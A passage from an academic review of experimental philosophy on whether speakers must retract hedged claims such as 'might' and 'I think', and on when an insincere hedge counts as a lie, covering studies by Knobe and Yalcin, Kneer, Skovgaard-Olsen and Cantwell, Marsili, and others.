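Kneer goes further and argues that we should not expect any such duty, because people do not think a claim has to be true for someone to assert it. In a study of more than 1,000 people in the United States, Germany and Japan, Kneer found that participants thought a speaker with good evidence should make a claim even when it was false. Kneer argues that it would be odd if the standard for retracting a claim were stricter than the standard for making it. But this does not seem odd, because a speaker can have better evidence by the time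 the question of retracting comes up. Once Sherlock Holmes learns that the gardener did it, letting his accusation of the butler stand could send an innocent man to prison.

### What is wrong with the story about Sally

All these experiments carry over a flaw from Knobe and Yalcin's version of the Boston story. Before she speaks, Sally decides that she can't be certain where Joe is, so it makes sense for her to say "Joe might be in Boston." But in the comparison version she says that Joe *is* in Boston, even though she has just decided that she can't be certain where he is.

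Her bare assertion is therefore both false and unsupported by her evidence. Some participants may have wanted her to withdraw it because she overclaimed, and would have said the same even if Joe had been in Boston. In that case, the comparison with "might" mixes the effect of hedging with the effect of saying only what one's evidence supports. This probably makes the hedge look more protective than it would if Sally had had good grounds for either remark.

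The flaw also affects the "I think" version. The story gives Sally no reason to favour Boston over other cities and doesn't mention that she does. When she says "I think Joe is in Boston", a reader could reasonably wonder whether she thinks so. If she doesn't, her statement is false even on the most literal reading. People called the "I think" statement false more often than the "might" statement, perhaps partly for this reason and partly because it more strongly suggests that Joe is in Boston.

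The main finding still holds, because the difference between calling a "might" claim false and thinking it appropriate to withdraw it does not depend on the bare assertion. The flaw also makes the American result more surprising, since participants hesitated to require a retraction from someone who had been both wrong and reckless.

A better version would give Sally good but inconclusive evidence, such as an itinerary that puts Joe in Boston until Friday, and have him change his plans without telling anyone. All three remarks would then be reasonable when she made them. Adding a version in which Joe really is in Boston would help show how much of the demand for retraction depends on Sally's evidence and how much on Joe's location.

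### Public and private statements

The "required" ratings may also be low because nobody in the story could still be misled by the time the question of retraction comes up. Sally is speaking only to George, who already knows from the email that Joe is in Berkeley and has said so, so a formal withdrawal would achieve almost nothing.

Researchers in Spain have tested whether a larger audience makes retraction more pressing. In one story, a former professional basketball player comments on the young Luka Dončić just after a team in the American league recruits him. The commentator says either that Dončić is a lousy player or that he moves too slowly from side to side to reach the top. Dončić then becomes one of the best players in the league. Some participants read that the commentator said this on prime-time television, and others that he said it to a friend at home. They then rated whether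 the audience might ask him to retract and whether he *should* retract.

In the larger of two experiments, 361 people rated how much they agreed that the speaker should retract, and their ratings averaged 4.99 across all the stories. Agreement was significantly higher for public statements than for private ones, although the effect was small. The smaller experiment, with 69 students, had found the same difference. Participants also seemed to be aware of this difference. When asked what matters in deciding whether someone must retract, they rated the importance of the statement being public at 5.90 and the importance of it being private at 3.95.

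The researchers conclude from their results that retraction is mandatory after all when a claim turns out to be false. Their question does not quite support this, because "should" is weaker than "required". A guest should write to thank the host, but few people would say it is required. The version in which the commentator calls Dončić lousy also ends with a statement that the commentator will judge more carefully in future, which suggests that he was careless. Participants may also have had an apology in mind. In a large collection of English texts from the web, "apologize" is the second most common word that writers join to "retract" with "and" or "or", and the researchers acknowledge that people may confuse the two.

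These experiments compared statements of fact with evaluations, not hedged claims with bare ones, but the audience plausibly matters for hedges too. If an expert says on television that a medicine might be dangerous, and a trial then shows that it is safe, thousands of viewers may go on avoiding it. Even if the expert's remark was true when made, there would still be a strong case for telling viewers to disregard it. We should therefore be careful about generalising from Sally's chat with George to cases where many people rely on a hedged claim and have no other source of correction.

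### Why withdraw a claim that was not false?

The expert's case suggests that the experiments about Sally may be measuring whether people think a speaker should undo a remark's effects on the conversation. A speaker can want to do that without admitting that the remark was false.

Khoo (2015), in *Modal Disagreements*, develops this idea for people who reject someone else's claim. Philosophers have tended to assume that rejecting an assertion is the same as calling it false, and Khoo offers counterexamples. Suppose someone says "Jim ate some of the cookies", and a friend answers "No, he ate all of the cookies." If Jim ate them all, he ate some, so the first remark was true. The friend is objecting to the suggestion that some are left.

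Khoo explains "might" using the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's notion of common ground, which is roughly everything that all the participants in a conversation accept and take each other to accept. A speaker who makes a bare assertion proposes adding something to the common ground, while a speaker who says "Joe might be in Boston" proposes only leaving out the claim that Joe is somewhere else, so that Boston remains a possibility.

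This explains how participants in Khoo's experiment could reject "Fat Tony might be dead" without considering it false. They knew that Fat Tony was alive, so they had good reason not to keep open the possibility that he was dead, whatever evidence the expert had. The linguist Deniz Rudin has since developed a theory with the same result. In Rudin's theory, the truth of a "might" claim depends on the speaker's information, but whether to reject it depends on the information of the person deciding.

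Knobe and Yalcin suggest extending the idea from rejection to retraction. They propose that a speaker who retracts a remark indicates that she no longer wants the common ground to reflect the change it made. When Sally said "might", she asked George to keep open the possibility that Joe was in Boston. The email settles that Joe is in Berkeley, so her request no longer has a point, and she cancels it by saying "scratch that". Her retraction does not imply that Boston was not a real possibility when she said "might".

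The proposal also explains why the two ratings agree for a bare assertion. A speaker who says "Joe is in Boston" is asking George to accept that Joe is there. This is bad to accept simply because it is false, so the reason for calling the claim false is also the reason for withdrawing it, whereas with "might" the two reasons differ.

This view also covers cases where people take back something that is neither true nor false. For example, a manager who tells an assistant to book a room can say "scratch that" after learning that the meeting is off, even though an instruction cannot be false. A theory that ties retraction to falsity needs a separate explanation for such cases.

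Phillips and Mandelkern show how the account covers "I think". Suppose Sally says she thinks Joe is in Boston, and George believes her. It is now common ground that she thinks so. A claim is common ground only if everyone in the conversation accepts it, and Sally does not accept that Joe is elsewhere. So "Joe is not in Boston" cannot be common ground, and the possibility that he is there remains open, just as if she had said "might". She can later withdraw the suggestion without denying that she once held the opinion.

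The account needs some limits, though. If Sally asks "Is Joe in Boston?" and George says no, she no longer wants the question to be open, but it would be strange for her to take it back, since it got her an answer. We could say that her "might" claim was useful too, because it kept a possibility under consideration until the evidence ruled it out. The account therefore has to explain why "scratch that" suits the "might" claim but not the question. Perhaps a speaker who says "might" is recommending that a possibility be taken seriously, and the recommendation turned out to be unhelpful, whereas a speaker who asks a question recommends nothing. Knobe and Yalcin present their idea as a direction for further research, and they note that it does not yet predict people's judgements about truth.

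Kneer finds the account plausible but thinks that an appeal to what remarks imply would work equally well. In Marques's example, someone tells a driver that there is a petrol station round the corner, then realises that the driver will expect it to be open. The speaker may take the remark back even though there is a petrol station there. Similarly, Sally's "might" could suggest that her information was up to date or that Boston was a good place to start looking. When she says "I guess I was wrong", she may mean that one of those suggestions was wrong rather than the "might" claim itself. This answers MacFarlane's question about what she could have been wrong about.

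### The relativist reply

Beddor and Egan offer a relativist explanation of why judgments about falsity and retraction differ. On their flexible version of the theory, people can judge the truth of a "might" claim by the speaker's original information or by their own. They argue that retraction lacks this flexibility, because retracting a claim publicly signals that the speaker no longer accepts it, and what Sally accepts now depends on what she knows now. So participants could call her remark true based on what she knew before the email, and still call retraction appropriate based on what she knew after it.

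This fits Knobe and Yalcin's averages well, but it does not explain why people deny that Sally is required to retract. Zeman (2024), in *Relativism and Retraction*, offers relativists two responses. They could give up the idea that retraction is ever a duty. Zeman thinks they would still have the best explanation of how it makes sense that people sometimes take back "might" claims. Or they could say that retraction is a duty only in certain circumstances.

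Zeman prefers to restrict it, and proposes a new rule. A speaker must retract an earlier claim if it is not true as assessed now and the perspective used to assess it now differs from the one used originally. (For "might" claims, a perspective is a body of information.) The rule allows people to go on judging Sally's claim by the information she had when she made it, in which case she has no duty to withdraw it. Zeman suggests that participants in the experiments by Kneer and Marques may have done this, since neither experimenter controlled whose perspective they adopted.

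That criticism of the experiments is fair, but the rule has its own problems. If a claim was true on the speaker's original information, it can only stop being true if the perspective changes, so the second condition adds nothing. The condition matters only when the claim was false from the start. Suppose Sally had overlooked a note on her own desk saying that Joe was in Berkeley, and we judge her claim by the information she had, including the note. The claim is not true, but the perspective has not changed, so Zeman's rule does not require her to retract it. This is backwards, because she has more reason to withdraw a careless mistake than a sensible remark that later evidence undermined.

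Marques objects that the rule still requires retraction too often. In von Fintel and Gillies's example about the keys, Alex refuses to take the claim back, insisting on having said only that they *might* be in the drawer. Billy has looked and judges the claim with new information, so both of Zeman's conditions seem to hold, yet Alex's refusal is reasonable. Zeman could reply that Alex is still judging the claim by the earlier information. But then a relativist can explain any refusal by saying that the speaker used the earlier information, and any retraction by saying that the speaker used the new information. Kneer had already warned that flexible relativism could become a theory on which anything goes.

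Zeman argues that the perspective listeners take depends on how important the original speaker's situation is to the matter at hand. In the lottery case, they would judge "I might win" by what the buyer knew at the time. This is sensible, but importance is hard to measure independently of the judgements it is supposed to explain.

Zeman also argues that the experiments show a link between retraction and falsity, because about half of Knobe and Yalcin's participants who considered retraction appropriate also judged the claim false. But no participant answered both questions, so the experiment cannot show how many would have made both judgments.

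The result for "I think" is probably the hardest for relativists to explain. People consider it just as appropriate to take back "I think Joe is in Boston" as "Joe might be in Boston", and relativism about "I think" is no more believable here than it was in the strep story. If we can explain retraction in both cases as withdrawing a suggestion, then the fact that people sometimes retract "might" claims is no reason to be a relativist.

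Researchers could test Zeman's suggestion with the strep throat story. They could tell some participants that John needs to know whether he is ill and others that he is checking his doctor's competence, then ask whether the doctor is required to take back "You probably don't have strep throat". If people answer from whichever perspective matters to John, the "required" ratings should rise sharply when his health is at issue. If the ratings stay low in both versions, it will be hard to attribute the earlier results to participants adopting the wrong perspective.

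## Judgements that a hedged claim is neither true nor false, and what averages hide

Several of the average ratings for "might" and "could" claims are close to 4, the middle of the seven-point scale, but an average cannot show whether individual participants judged these claims neither true nor false. A person who answers "neither" could also mean any of three things, and the average cannot show which.

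The person might mean that the statement has no truth value, as expressivists hold. Neither "true" nor "false" would then apply to it, just as neither applies to "Good morning".

Someone else might say "neither" because Sally's remark was not false and she doesn't need to take it back. Those are two separate judgements, one about truth and one about retraction, and a contextualist who thinks the remark was true would make both.

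The respondent may also be undecided. A person can feel sure that the remark is either true or false without knowing which, or can find the question confusing. In both cases, the answer is evidence only about the respondent's state of mind.

These attitudes lead to different answers when a researcher asks about truth and falsity separately. Someone who thinks the remark has no truth value should disagree with both "What Sally said is true" and "What Sally said is false". Someone who thinks Sally has nothing to correct will usually agree that the remark is true. An undecided person will choose 4 both times.

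### What a mean of 4 can hide

Suppose fourteen people rate their agreement that Sally's remark is false. The table shows three invented sets of ratings with the same mean but different standard deviations.

| What the fourteen people do | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All choose 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Two choose each number from 1 to 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Seven choose 1 and seven choose 7 | 4 | 3 |

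An average of 4 could come from fourteen undecided people who all chose 4, or from an even split between 1 and 7 in which nobody was undecided. Averages away from the middle can mislead too. Knobe and Yalcin found a mean of about 3 when they asked whether Sally's "might" claim was false. That could reflect mild disagreement from everyone, or a firm minority who thought she had spoken falsely, since the mean is also 3 if two thirds of people choose 1 and one third choose 7.

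Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell (2023), in *Norm Conflicts and Epistemic Modals*, re-examined the spread of answers in two earlier studies. Participants' agreement with Fat Tony averaged 4.86 when he called Expert B's "might" claim true and 3.19 when he called it false, with standard deviations of 2.34 and 2.31. Both are larger than the 2 we would get if answers were spread evenly over the scale. The standard deviations for Khoo and Phillips's two inspectors, who disagreed about what "could" have happened, were 2.14 and 2.06. By contrast, the standard deviation was only 0.62 when Fat Tony called the bare assertion false. The middling averages for "might" therefore came from many people agreeing and many disagreeing, not from a shared lukewarm view.

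The reanalysis is less useful for counting the undecided, because its graphs leave out participants who chose 4, the midpoint. However, approval of Expert B's "I was wrong" averaged 4.04 with a standard deviation of 1.63, which is small enough that many participants may really have been near the middle.

The same figures can be used to test roughly whether people think "might" claims have no truth value. If people treat "true" and "false" as opposites, someone who gives 6 to one should give 2 to the other, and the two averages should add up to 8. Anyone who strongly rejects both lowers the total. For Fat Tony's verdicts on Expert B, the averages add up to 8.05, so there is no sign of a large group that rejected both. The test is not conclusive, because different people rated the two verdicts, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which would raise the total. The total of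 8.80 for the bare assertion suggests some such tendency. The test also cannot detect indecision, since two ratings of 4 add up to 8 as well.

### Sorting people by their answers

A large standard deviation shows that people disagree, but not whether each person has a settled view. Katz's yes-or-no results, where about half of participants saw a conflict, could likewise come from two groups with firm, opposing views or from everyone guessing. To tell which, researchers have to ask the same person about several cases, as Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell did in a new experiment.

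They wanted to know whether participants followed contextualism, relativism or another theory, which Cantwell calls objectivism. Under objectivism, whether a "might" claim is true depends on all the facts, not on what anyone knows at the time. If Joe is in Berkeley, "Joe might be in Boston" was false from the start, even though Sally was fully justified in saying it.

The final sample was 540 English speakers, who each read twelve short stories that included clock times. In one, Heth and Jed are waiting in a coffee shop for Fred. A man approaches, and at 14:10 Jed, who has poor eyesight, says "That person might be Fred." At 14:12 Cindy, a security worker watching through a camera, sees the man close up and says to herself that he can't be Fred, because Fred has a scar. Participants answered yes or no to four questions. Was Jed justified? Was his statement true at 14:10? Is that statement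 true now, at 14:12? Can his statement and Cindy's both be true?

In other stories, the speaker made a bare assertion or said "for all we know". Each participant saw each wording four times. The table shows how often participants answered yes.

| Wording | Justified | True at the time | True now | Both can be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 75% | 39% | 12% | 17% |
| "Might" | 91% | 71% | 21% | 34% |
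| "For all we know" | 89% | 71% | 27% | 41% |

Participants then compared three fictional people's answers about one of the "might" stories. John said the claim was true at 14:10 but no longer true at 14:12, as relativism predicts. Robert, the contextualist, said it was true at both times, and Simon, the objectivist, said it was true at neither. The other two complained about each man's answer, saying it made no sense. Participants judged whether each complaint was compelling and chose the one person whose work deserved approval. On the recruitment site, approval determines whether a worker gets paid.

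Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell sorted the participants using latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar sets of answers. Three groups fitted the data better than one, two or four. The relativist group had 316 members (58 per cent), the contextualist group 128 (24 per cent) and the objectivist group 96 (18 per cent).

People chose among three answers, so it is unsurprising that they fell into three groups, and nearly everyone in each group had approved the answer it was named after. But the groups also differed in their earlier judgements about the twelve stories, broadly as the theories predict. In the relativist group, the estimated chance of calling a "might" claim true fell by 85 percentage points between the two times. Objectivists were 50 points less likely than relativists to call it true at the earlier time. Contextualists' judgements fit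 their theory least well. They were 40 points more likely than relativists to call the claim still true at the later time, but relativists hardly ever did so, so contextualists probably did so no more than about half the time.

The answers about "for all we know" are a reason to doubt that the 58 per cent result supports relativism, even though it looks like a striking success after so many results against the theory. Someone who says "For all we know, that person is Fred" is explicitly talking about what the speakers know at that moment, so even a relativist expects the statement to stay true. Yet the relativist group judged that it had stopped being true, just as they did with "might". Across all participants, even the bare assertion fell from 39 to 12 per cent, although nobody thinks the man's identity changed in two minutes. The clocks and the paired questions may have encouraged people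 to change their answers.

The groups may also include people who would have preferred to say "neither". Simon answered that the claim was "not true" at either time, and an expressivist could say the same, since a claim without a truth value is not true. In the complaint against Simon, his answer was taken to mean that the claim was false. That may have deterred such people from siding with him, but they had no better option. Some of the 18 per cent could therefore be expressivists.

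### Relativists who do not ask for a retraction

A week later, 438 of the participants judged speakers who refused to take back a claim. In one of eighteen stories, a defence lawyer says that someone might have planted the blood at a crime scene, but a forensic test then rules this out. The lawyer concedes that the prosecutor is right, but insists that the claim was true at the time and won't take it back. Participants said whether the lawyer should have taken it back by saying "Oh, then I guess I was wrong".

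Relativism and objectivism predict that people will want this retraction, and contextualism predicts that they won't. The relativist group showed no strong preference for it. They were less inclined to demand a retraction of "might" claims than of bare assertions, and no more inclined to demand one than for "for all we know" claims. Objectivists demanded it more often than relativists, by more than 20 percentage points, but only objectivists with some training in logic treated "might" claims like bare assertions. If such training was equally common in all three groups, these logic-trained objectivists made up about one participant in twenty.

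Participants wanted the lawyer to add "I guess I was wrong" after a bare assertion, even though the lawyer had already made the same concession as for the hedged claim. This counts against a possible defence of relativism, that the concession made the further admission seem unnecessary.

In a further experiment with 207 people, some participants predicted whether most participants would want a retraction, and estimated the risk that others would criticise a speaker who refused. Both figures were lower for "might" than for bare assertions, and about the same as for "As of Monday, for all we know". If English speakers followed a rule that they must retract outdated "might" claims, they would presumably expect one another to enforce it.

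Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell suggest that people see a "might" claim as a hedged assertion, which carries less risk for the speaker. They cite the philosopher Timothy Williamson's example of a detective who concludes that Smith must be guilty but does not regard the earlier remark "Smith may be innocent" as a mistake. The results pose a difficulty for MacFarlane, because the people whose judgements about truth look most relativist do not clearly recognise a duty to retract.

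### What participants mean by "true"

Participants described a bare assertion such as "That person is Fred" as true at 14:10 in 39 per cent of answers, although the man was never Fred. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell argue that participants can distinguish truth from justification, because participants called these assertions justified much more often than true. That is evidence that many can, but it does not explain why so many answers described a false assertion as true.

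A possible explanation comes from a debate about proper names. In *Reference and the ambiguity of truth‐value judgments*, Domaneschi and Vignolo (2020) criticised an experiment about Ivy, a student who has heard nothing about Tsu Ch'ung Chih except that he discovered the dates of the solstices. In the story, he stole the discovery from another astronomer, yet about a third of participants said that Ivy spoke truly when she called him a great astronomer. In an earlier paper, *Referential intuitions are still problematic*, Vignolo and Domaneschi suggested that these participants were thinking of the person she meant to talk about, the real discoverer. Their later diagnosis, which Marques quotes, is that "true" is ambiguous in such experiments. Some participants take it to mean true given the facts of the story, and others true given what the speaker believes.

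Marques warns that the same ambiguity could affect experiments on "might". People who deny that Sally's "might" claim is false may be contextualists, or they may mean only that it was right from her point of view. A bare assertion is a better test of the ambiguity, because every theory implies that "Joe is in Boston" is false if he is in Berkeley. Anyone who knows he is in Berkeley and still calls the sentence true must mean something else by "true".

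Ricciardi and Reuter, in *Truth and Perspective*, ran this test with 435 people and two stories. One story fixes the flaw in the original story about Sally by giving her good evidence. Joe told her the night before that he would be in Boston for a job interview, which the employer then cancelled. She says "Joe is in Boston". Each participant answered one of six questions. The questions in the table are worded for this story, but the percentages combine both stories.

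| Question about the bare assertion | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Did Sally speak in a true way about the subject matter? | 90% |
| Has Sally said the truth? | 74% |
| Is Sally's answer true? | 41% |
| Is it true what Sally said? | 40% |
| Is the statement enclosed within quotation marks true? | 17% |
| Is it true that Joe is in Boston? | 3% |

All these participants had correctly answered a separate question about where the missing person was. Of those who said yes to the question about truth, 76 per cent reported taking the speaker's perspective, compared with 16 per cent of those who said no. Ricciardi and Reuter consider four explanations. "True" may have two meanings, or it may always involve somebody's perspective. People may add the speaker's perspective only when the question mentions the speaker, which is closest to Domaneschi and Vignolo's idea. Or they may confuse "true" with "truthful".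 The experiment does not show which explanation is right, but any of them could distort answers about "what Sally said".

This casts doubt on part of the original Boston result. Only Sally's "might" claim fitted her evidence, so anyone who judged truth by that evidence would call the claim true and her bare assertion false. Some of the difference between the two ratings may therefore come from this reading of "true" rather than from the meaning of "might".

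Ricciardi and Reuter recommend asking about the sentence itself, as in "Is it true that Joe is in Boston?", but this does not work for hedges. "Is it true that Joe might be in Boston?" can lead participants to apply "might" to their own information. Since they know he is in Berkeley, a contextualist would answer no, like everyone else.

The ambiguity does not show up in every experiment. In *The importance of being earnest*, Cremers, Fricke and Onea (2022) described a dice game in which an onlooker, Sue, announces the outcome before the game ends. When people were asked whether her statement was true, the answer was correct or Sue was right, their responses depended on how the game ended, not on the odds when she spoke. The odds did affect whether they thought she was justified. Perhaps people are more generous to a speaker who trusted a friend's word than to one who guessed the outcome of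 a dice game.

### The choice of answers

Cremers and colleagues also compared answer formats by having some of their 1,069 participants answer yes or no and others use a seven-point scale. The results were very similar, although detecting the same effect took fewer people with the scale. The choice between these two formats therefore probably explains little of the disagreement about "might". But neither format lets people say that a claim has no truth value. On a scale, someone who thinks so may choose the midpoint, as an undecided person might. If the yes-or-no question is whether the claim is true, they have to answer no, just like someone who thinks it is false.

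Kneer did offer a third option, in an experiment about taste. The experiment uses a story by the philosophers Dinges and Zakkou in which you once told your friend Paul that a bubblegum called Yumble isn't tasty. You have since come to like it, and Paul reminds you of what you said. Dinges and Zakkou asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to give each of two replies, "What I said was false. Yumble is tasty" and "What I said was true. Still, Yumble is tasty." Both replies averaged around 50.

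Kneer thought the "true" reply sounded confused, and changed its ending to "At the time I didn't find Yumble tasty." In a new experiment with 239 people, that reply's average rating rose above 80. The average for the "false" reply fell below 25, although its wording had not changed. So the earlier ratings near the middle probably reflected a poor choice of replies rather than indecision about whether the old remark was true.

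Kneer then asked 145 people to choose between the "false" reply, a similar "true" reply and "Neither". More than three quarters chose "true", fewer than one in ten chose "false", and hardly anyone chose "Neither". This does not show that people would avoid "Neither" when judging claims with "might", because "tasty" is not a hedge and the speaker's tastes changed without any new evidence that the original remark was mistaken. Choosing "Neither" also meant only that the participant would give neither reply to Paul, so someone could choose it while believing that the original remark was true, or that it was false.

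No published experiment appears to offer "neither true nor false" or "can't say" as a verdict on "might" or "I think" claims. Adding that option could change the results considerably. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell discuss mental model theory, a psychological account of reasoning. In this theory, "It is possible that Joe is in Boston" presupposes that he may or may not be there. Once we learn that he isn't, the presupposition fails, and the claim may be neither true nor false. If so, many of the people who said that a "might" claim was no longer true would have chosen "neither" if they could.

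The missing experiment could use the story with the cancelled interview and have Sally say that Joe is in Boston, that he might be, or that she thinks he is. Participants would choose between "true", "false", "neither true nor false" and "I can't tell", and then say separately whether she is required to take back what she said. Each person should judge several such stories, so that researchers can distinguish firm opinions from guesses. To check that participants understand the options, researchers would also ask them to judge "Please call Joe", which is neither true nor false, and "Joe had eggs for breakfast", which is true or false although the story doesn't reveal which.

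If ordinary speakers agree with expressivists about "might", they should often choose "neither" for "Joe might be in Boston" but seldom for "I think Joe is in Boston", which literally reports only Sally's opinion. If they choose it equally often for both, a better explanation may be that they are unsure whether to judge the claim that Joe is in Boston or the whole statement.

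## When a hedged claim counts as a lie

Sally was wrong about where Joe was, but nothing in the story suggests that she lied. According to the traditional definition, a speaker lies if she states something she believes to be false and intends the hearer to believe it. *Lying as a scalar phenomenon* (Marsili, 2014) contrasts this with a newer definition, which doesn't require an intent to deceive but does require the speaker to genuinely assert something she believes to be false. The newer definition covers barefaced lies, as when a student denies cheating to a dean who knows about it. Most people seem to agree that these are lies. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, Arico and Fallis had students rate similar denials from 1 (definitely did not lie) to 7 (definitely lied), and the average was 6.88.

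On both definitions, a speaker lies only if she believes the claim is false. If Sally says "I think Joe is in Boston" and does think so, she isn't lying, even if Joe is somewhere else. The same would be true if she left out "I think", because an honest mistake isn't a lie.

Experiments on bare assertions support this. Turri and Turri, in *The Truth about Lying*, told participants about Jacob, whose friend Mary is wanted by federal agents. In one version, Jacob tells the agents where he believes Mary is, but he is mistaken. Of the 87 people in this version, 8 per cent said that he had lied or had not told the truth. Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer (2022), in *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, used an honest mistake as an attention check and excluded anyone who called it a lie. They excluded 31 of 402 people in total, including those who finished too quickly or had technical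 problems.

An older experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay gave a less clear result. Statements the speaker did not believe were false averaged 3.48 on a seven-point scale, below the midpoint but well above the bottom. Turri and Turri point out that the participants knew the experiment's purpose, which may have affected their answers. In any case, there is no obvious reason why adding "I think" would make an honest speaker look more like a liar.

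### Sincere and insincere hedges

A hedged remark is sincere if the speaker is in the state of mind it expresses. The table pairs Sally's state of mind with the facts for each hedge.

| Sally's remark | Her state of mind | Joe is in Boston | Joe is in Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think Joe is in Boston" | She thinks he is there | Sincere, embedded claim true | Sincere, embedded claim false |
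| "I think Joe is in Boston" | She thinks he is not there | **Insincere**, embedded claim true | **Insincere**, embedded claim false |
| "Joe might be in Boston" | She has not ruled Boston out | Sincere, embedded claim true | Sincere, embedded claim false |
| "Joe might be in Boston" | She has ruled Boston out | **Insincere**, embedded claim true | **Insincere**, embedded claim false |

Sally's sincerity does not depend on where Joe was. A listener who learns only that he was in Berkeley therefore cannot tell whether her hedged wrong answer was honest. For the same reason, tests of honesty in language models compare a model's statements with what it appears to believe.

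If Sally thinks that Joe is probably in Berkeley but has not ruled out Boston, she can sincerely say that he might be in Boston, but not that she thinks he is there.

### Can an insincere hedge be a lie?

Suppose Sally saw Joe in Berkeley an hour ago and wants George to waste his afternoon looking for Joe in Boston. She tells George "I think Joe is in Boston" or "Joe might be in Boston". She is trying to deceive George, but philosophers disagree about whether she is lying.

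There is a simple argument that she is lying. Read literally, "I think Joe is in Boston" reports her opinion, and she knows the report is false. So she has asserted something she believes to be false in order to deceive George, which satisfies both definitions.

The argument that Sally is lying when she says "Joe might be in Boston" depends on what "might" means. For a contextualist, her claim is false because her own information rules out Boston, and she knows this, so she is lying. A relativist can agree, since the claim is false as Sally assesses it. But if expressivism is correct, the claim is neither true nor false, so she cannot believe that it is false. An expressivist who wants to call her a liar needs a different definition, perhaps that lying is expressing a state of mind one is not in.

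Many standard definitions thus already allow insincere hedges to be lies, which may be why philosophers have paid little attention to them. But insincere hedges are a problem for the theory that a liar must present herself as knowing what she says, because a speaker who says "I think" does not. If this means that she cannot be lying, anyone could avoid ever lying by starting every sentence with "I think", which is a good reason to doubt the theory. Its defenders could reply that Sally does present herself as knowing her own opinion. That may be enough to make her a liar, but the lie would then be about her state of mind, whereas George wanted to know where to find Joe.

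Marsili, in *Lying and Certainty*, gives an example in which an insincere "I believe" seems clearly to be a lie. Pietro has won a lottery and is about to post his ticket to the right address. Luca wants to steal the ticket, so he tells Pietro that he believes the correct address is a different one. His plan depends on Pietro not accepting this, but becoming unsure enough to go out and check, leaving the ticket behind. A hedge suits this purpose because Luca is trying to create doubt.

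Marsili takes a different view of "maybe". Pablo is certain that it is not raining in Madrid, but tells Carmen, "Maybe it is raining in Madrid." Marsili thinks that Pablo has misled her without lying, because a liar has to assert something and Pablo has only put forward a hypothesis. If Carmen complains, he can answer that he only suggested it might be raining. Marsili compares this defence to the one open to people who mislead by telling the truth. For example, Saint Athanasius met his persecutors on the Nile, and they failed to recognise him. When they asked whether Athanasius was close by, he truthfully told them that Athanasius was not far away.

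The comparison is not quite right, because Athanasius believed everything he said, but Pablo did not think it might be raining. If Carmen complains that Pablo knew it was dry, he has no good answer. His defence works only if she accuses him of telling her that it *was* raining.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which claim the lie has to concern. Marsili asks whether the speaker has asserted the embedded claim, and thinks "maybe" is too weak to assert it. Marsili objects to the alternative of treating the hedge as part of what the speaker claims, because "Certainly it is raining" would then mean "I am certain that it is raining", and a speaker who was only fairly sure would be lying. The objection is fair for "certainly", which people often use just for emphasis, but less convincing for "I think", which people often use to report their opinions.

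Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue that a speaker needs no more confidence to assert something than to believe it. If they are right, "Joe is in Boston" and "I think Joe is in Boston" require the same confidence, and a speaker who doesn't believe Joe is there is equally insincere whichever she says. Anyone who thinks only the unhedged statement is a lie would have to explain the difference by her commitment to the claim, not her insincerity.

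### Degrees of belief and commitment

Marsili argues that insincerity and commitment both come in degrees, and that a lie requires enough of each. Suppose Erwin asks whether his cat is dead, and Niels, who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is, says no. Niels does not fully believe that his answer is false, so on a strict reading of the traditional definition he isn't lying. Marsili thinks he is lying, and proposes that an assertion is insincere if the speaker is more confident that it is false than that it is true.

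This rule needs changing for hedged statements. If Sally is only 30 per cent confident that Joe is in Boston, she can still honestly say that he might be there. Marsili therefore compares a speaker's confidence with the confidence her words imply. Suppose a political leader is 75 per cent confident that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. The leader could overstate this confidence by saying "Certainly Iraq has weapons of mass destruction", or understate it by replacing "certainly" with "perhaps". If "certainly" expresses 100 per cent confidence and "perhaps" 50 per cent, each misstates the leader's confidence by 25 points. Yet most of us would consider "certainly" more dishonest and "perhaps" merely cautious. Marsili argues that this is because a speaker who says "certainly" takes on more responsibility for the claim, which makes it worse to misrepresent her confidence.

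On this account, extra insincerity cannot make up for a lack of commitment, or vice versa. Pablo's "maybe" is completely insincere, but too weak to be a lie. If he had no idea about the weather and said "It is definitely raining in Madrid", he would be strongly committed, but Marsili would call this guessing or bullshit, not lying. "Probably" is strong enough, so a leader who says that Iraq probably has the weapons, while sure that it does not, is lying.

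It is less clear how far a speaker's confidence must differ from what she expresses before a hedged statement becomes a lie. The literal meanings of the hedges suggest that Sally would be insincere in saying "probably" if she thought Boston was no more likely than not, and in saying "might" only if she had ruled it out. But this treats the hedge as part of the claim, which Marsili wants to avoid.

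### Lies with a caveat attached

Arico and Fallis tested whether people excuse a liar who disclaims responsibility for what she says. Each of 216 philosophy undergraduates read four short stories, containing a plain lie, a plain truth, a barefaced lie and a lie with a caveat. In one of the stories with a caveat, Jamie has broken a friend's trophy at a party. She blames Mel, but adds that she was drunk and the room was crowded, "so I could be wrong". In another, Maria admits to her boyfriend that she wouldn't tell him if she had gone running without him, then tells him she didn't.

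The caveats did very little to lower the ratings. Lies with caveats averaged 6.34 on the seven-point scale, compared with 6.87 for plain lies and 1.09 for truths, and more than 90 per cent of participants rated them 5 or higher. Arico and Fallis call the ratings for caveated and plain lies similar, citing a weak correlation between them, but this is the wrong test because two sets of ratings can be correlated and still have different averages. Here the caveats lowered the average by about half a point.

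The experiment challenged the philosopher Thomas Carson, who defines lying as warranting, or implicitly guaranteeing, the truth of something one believes to be false. If Jamie's caveat cancels the guarantee, she isn't lying by this definition. Fallis has proposed instead that people lie when they say what they believe to be false while believing that the usual rule against doing so is in force. Jamie breaks this rule whether or not she offers a guarantee.

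Carson could reply that the caveats only weakened Jamie's guarantee that her story was true. Arico and Fallis think this unlikely and say the burden of proof is on their critics. But they did not ask participants how far Jamie was vouching for her story. She can easily be understood as still saying that Mel did it, since someone who says "I could be wrong" normally expects to be right.

These caveats also differ from a hedge like "might". Jamie says outright that Mel broke the trophy before she qualifies the claim, whereas someone who says "Mel might have broken your trophy" never makes the unqualified claim. Arico and Fallis also worded their questions to direct attention to the false claim and away from the caveat. In a story about a gambler, for example, they asked whether he had lied about gambling. Their results are therefore better evidence about "Mel broke it, I think" than about "Mel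 might have broken it".

### Dishonest statements that turn out to be true

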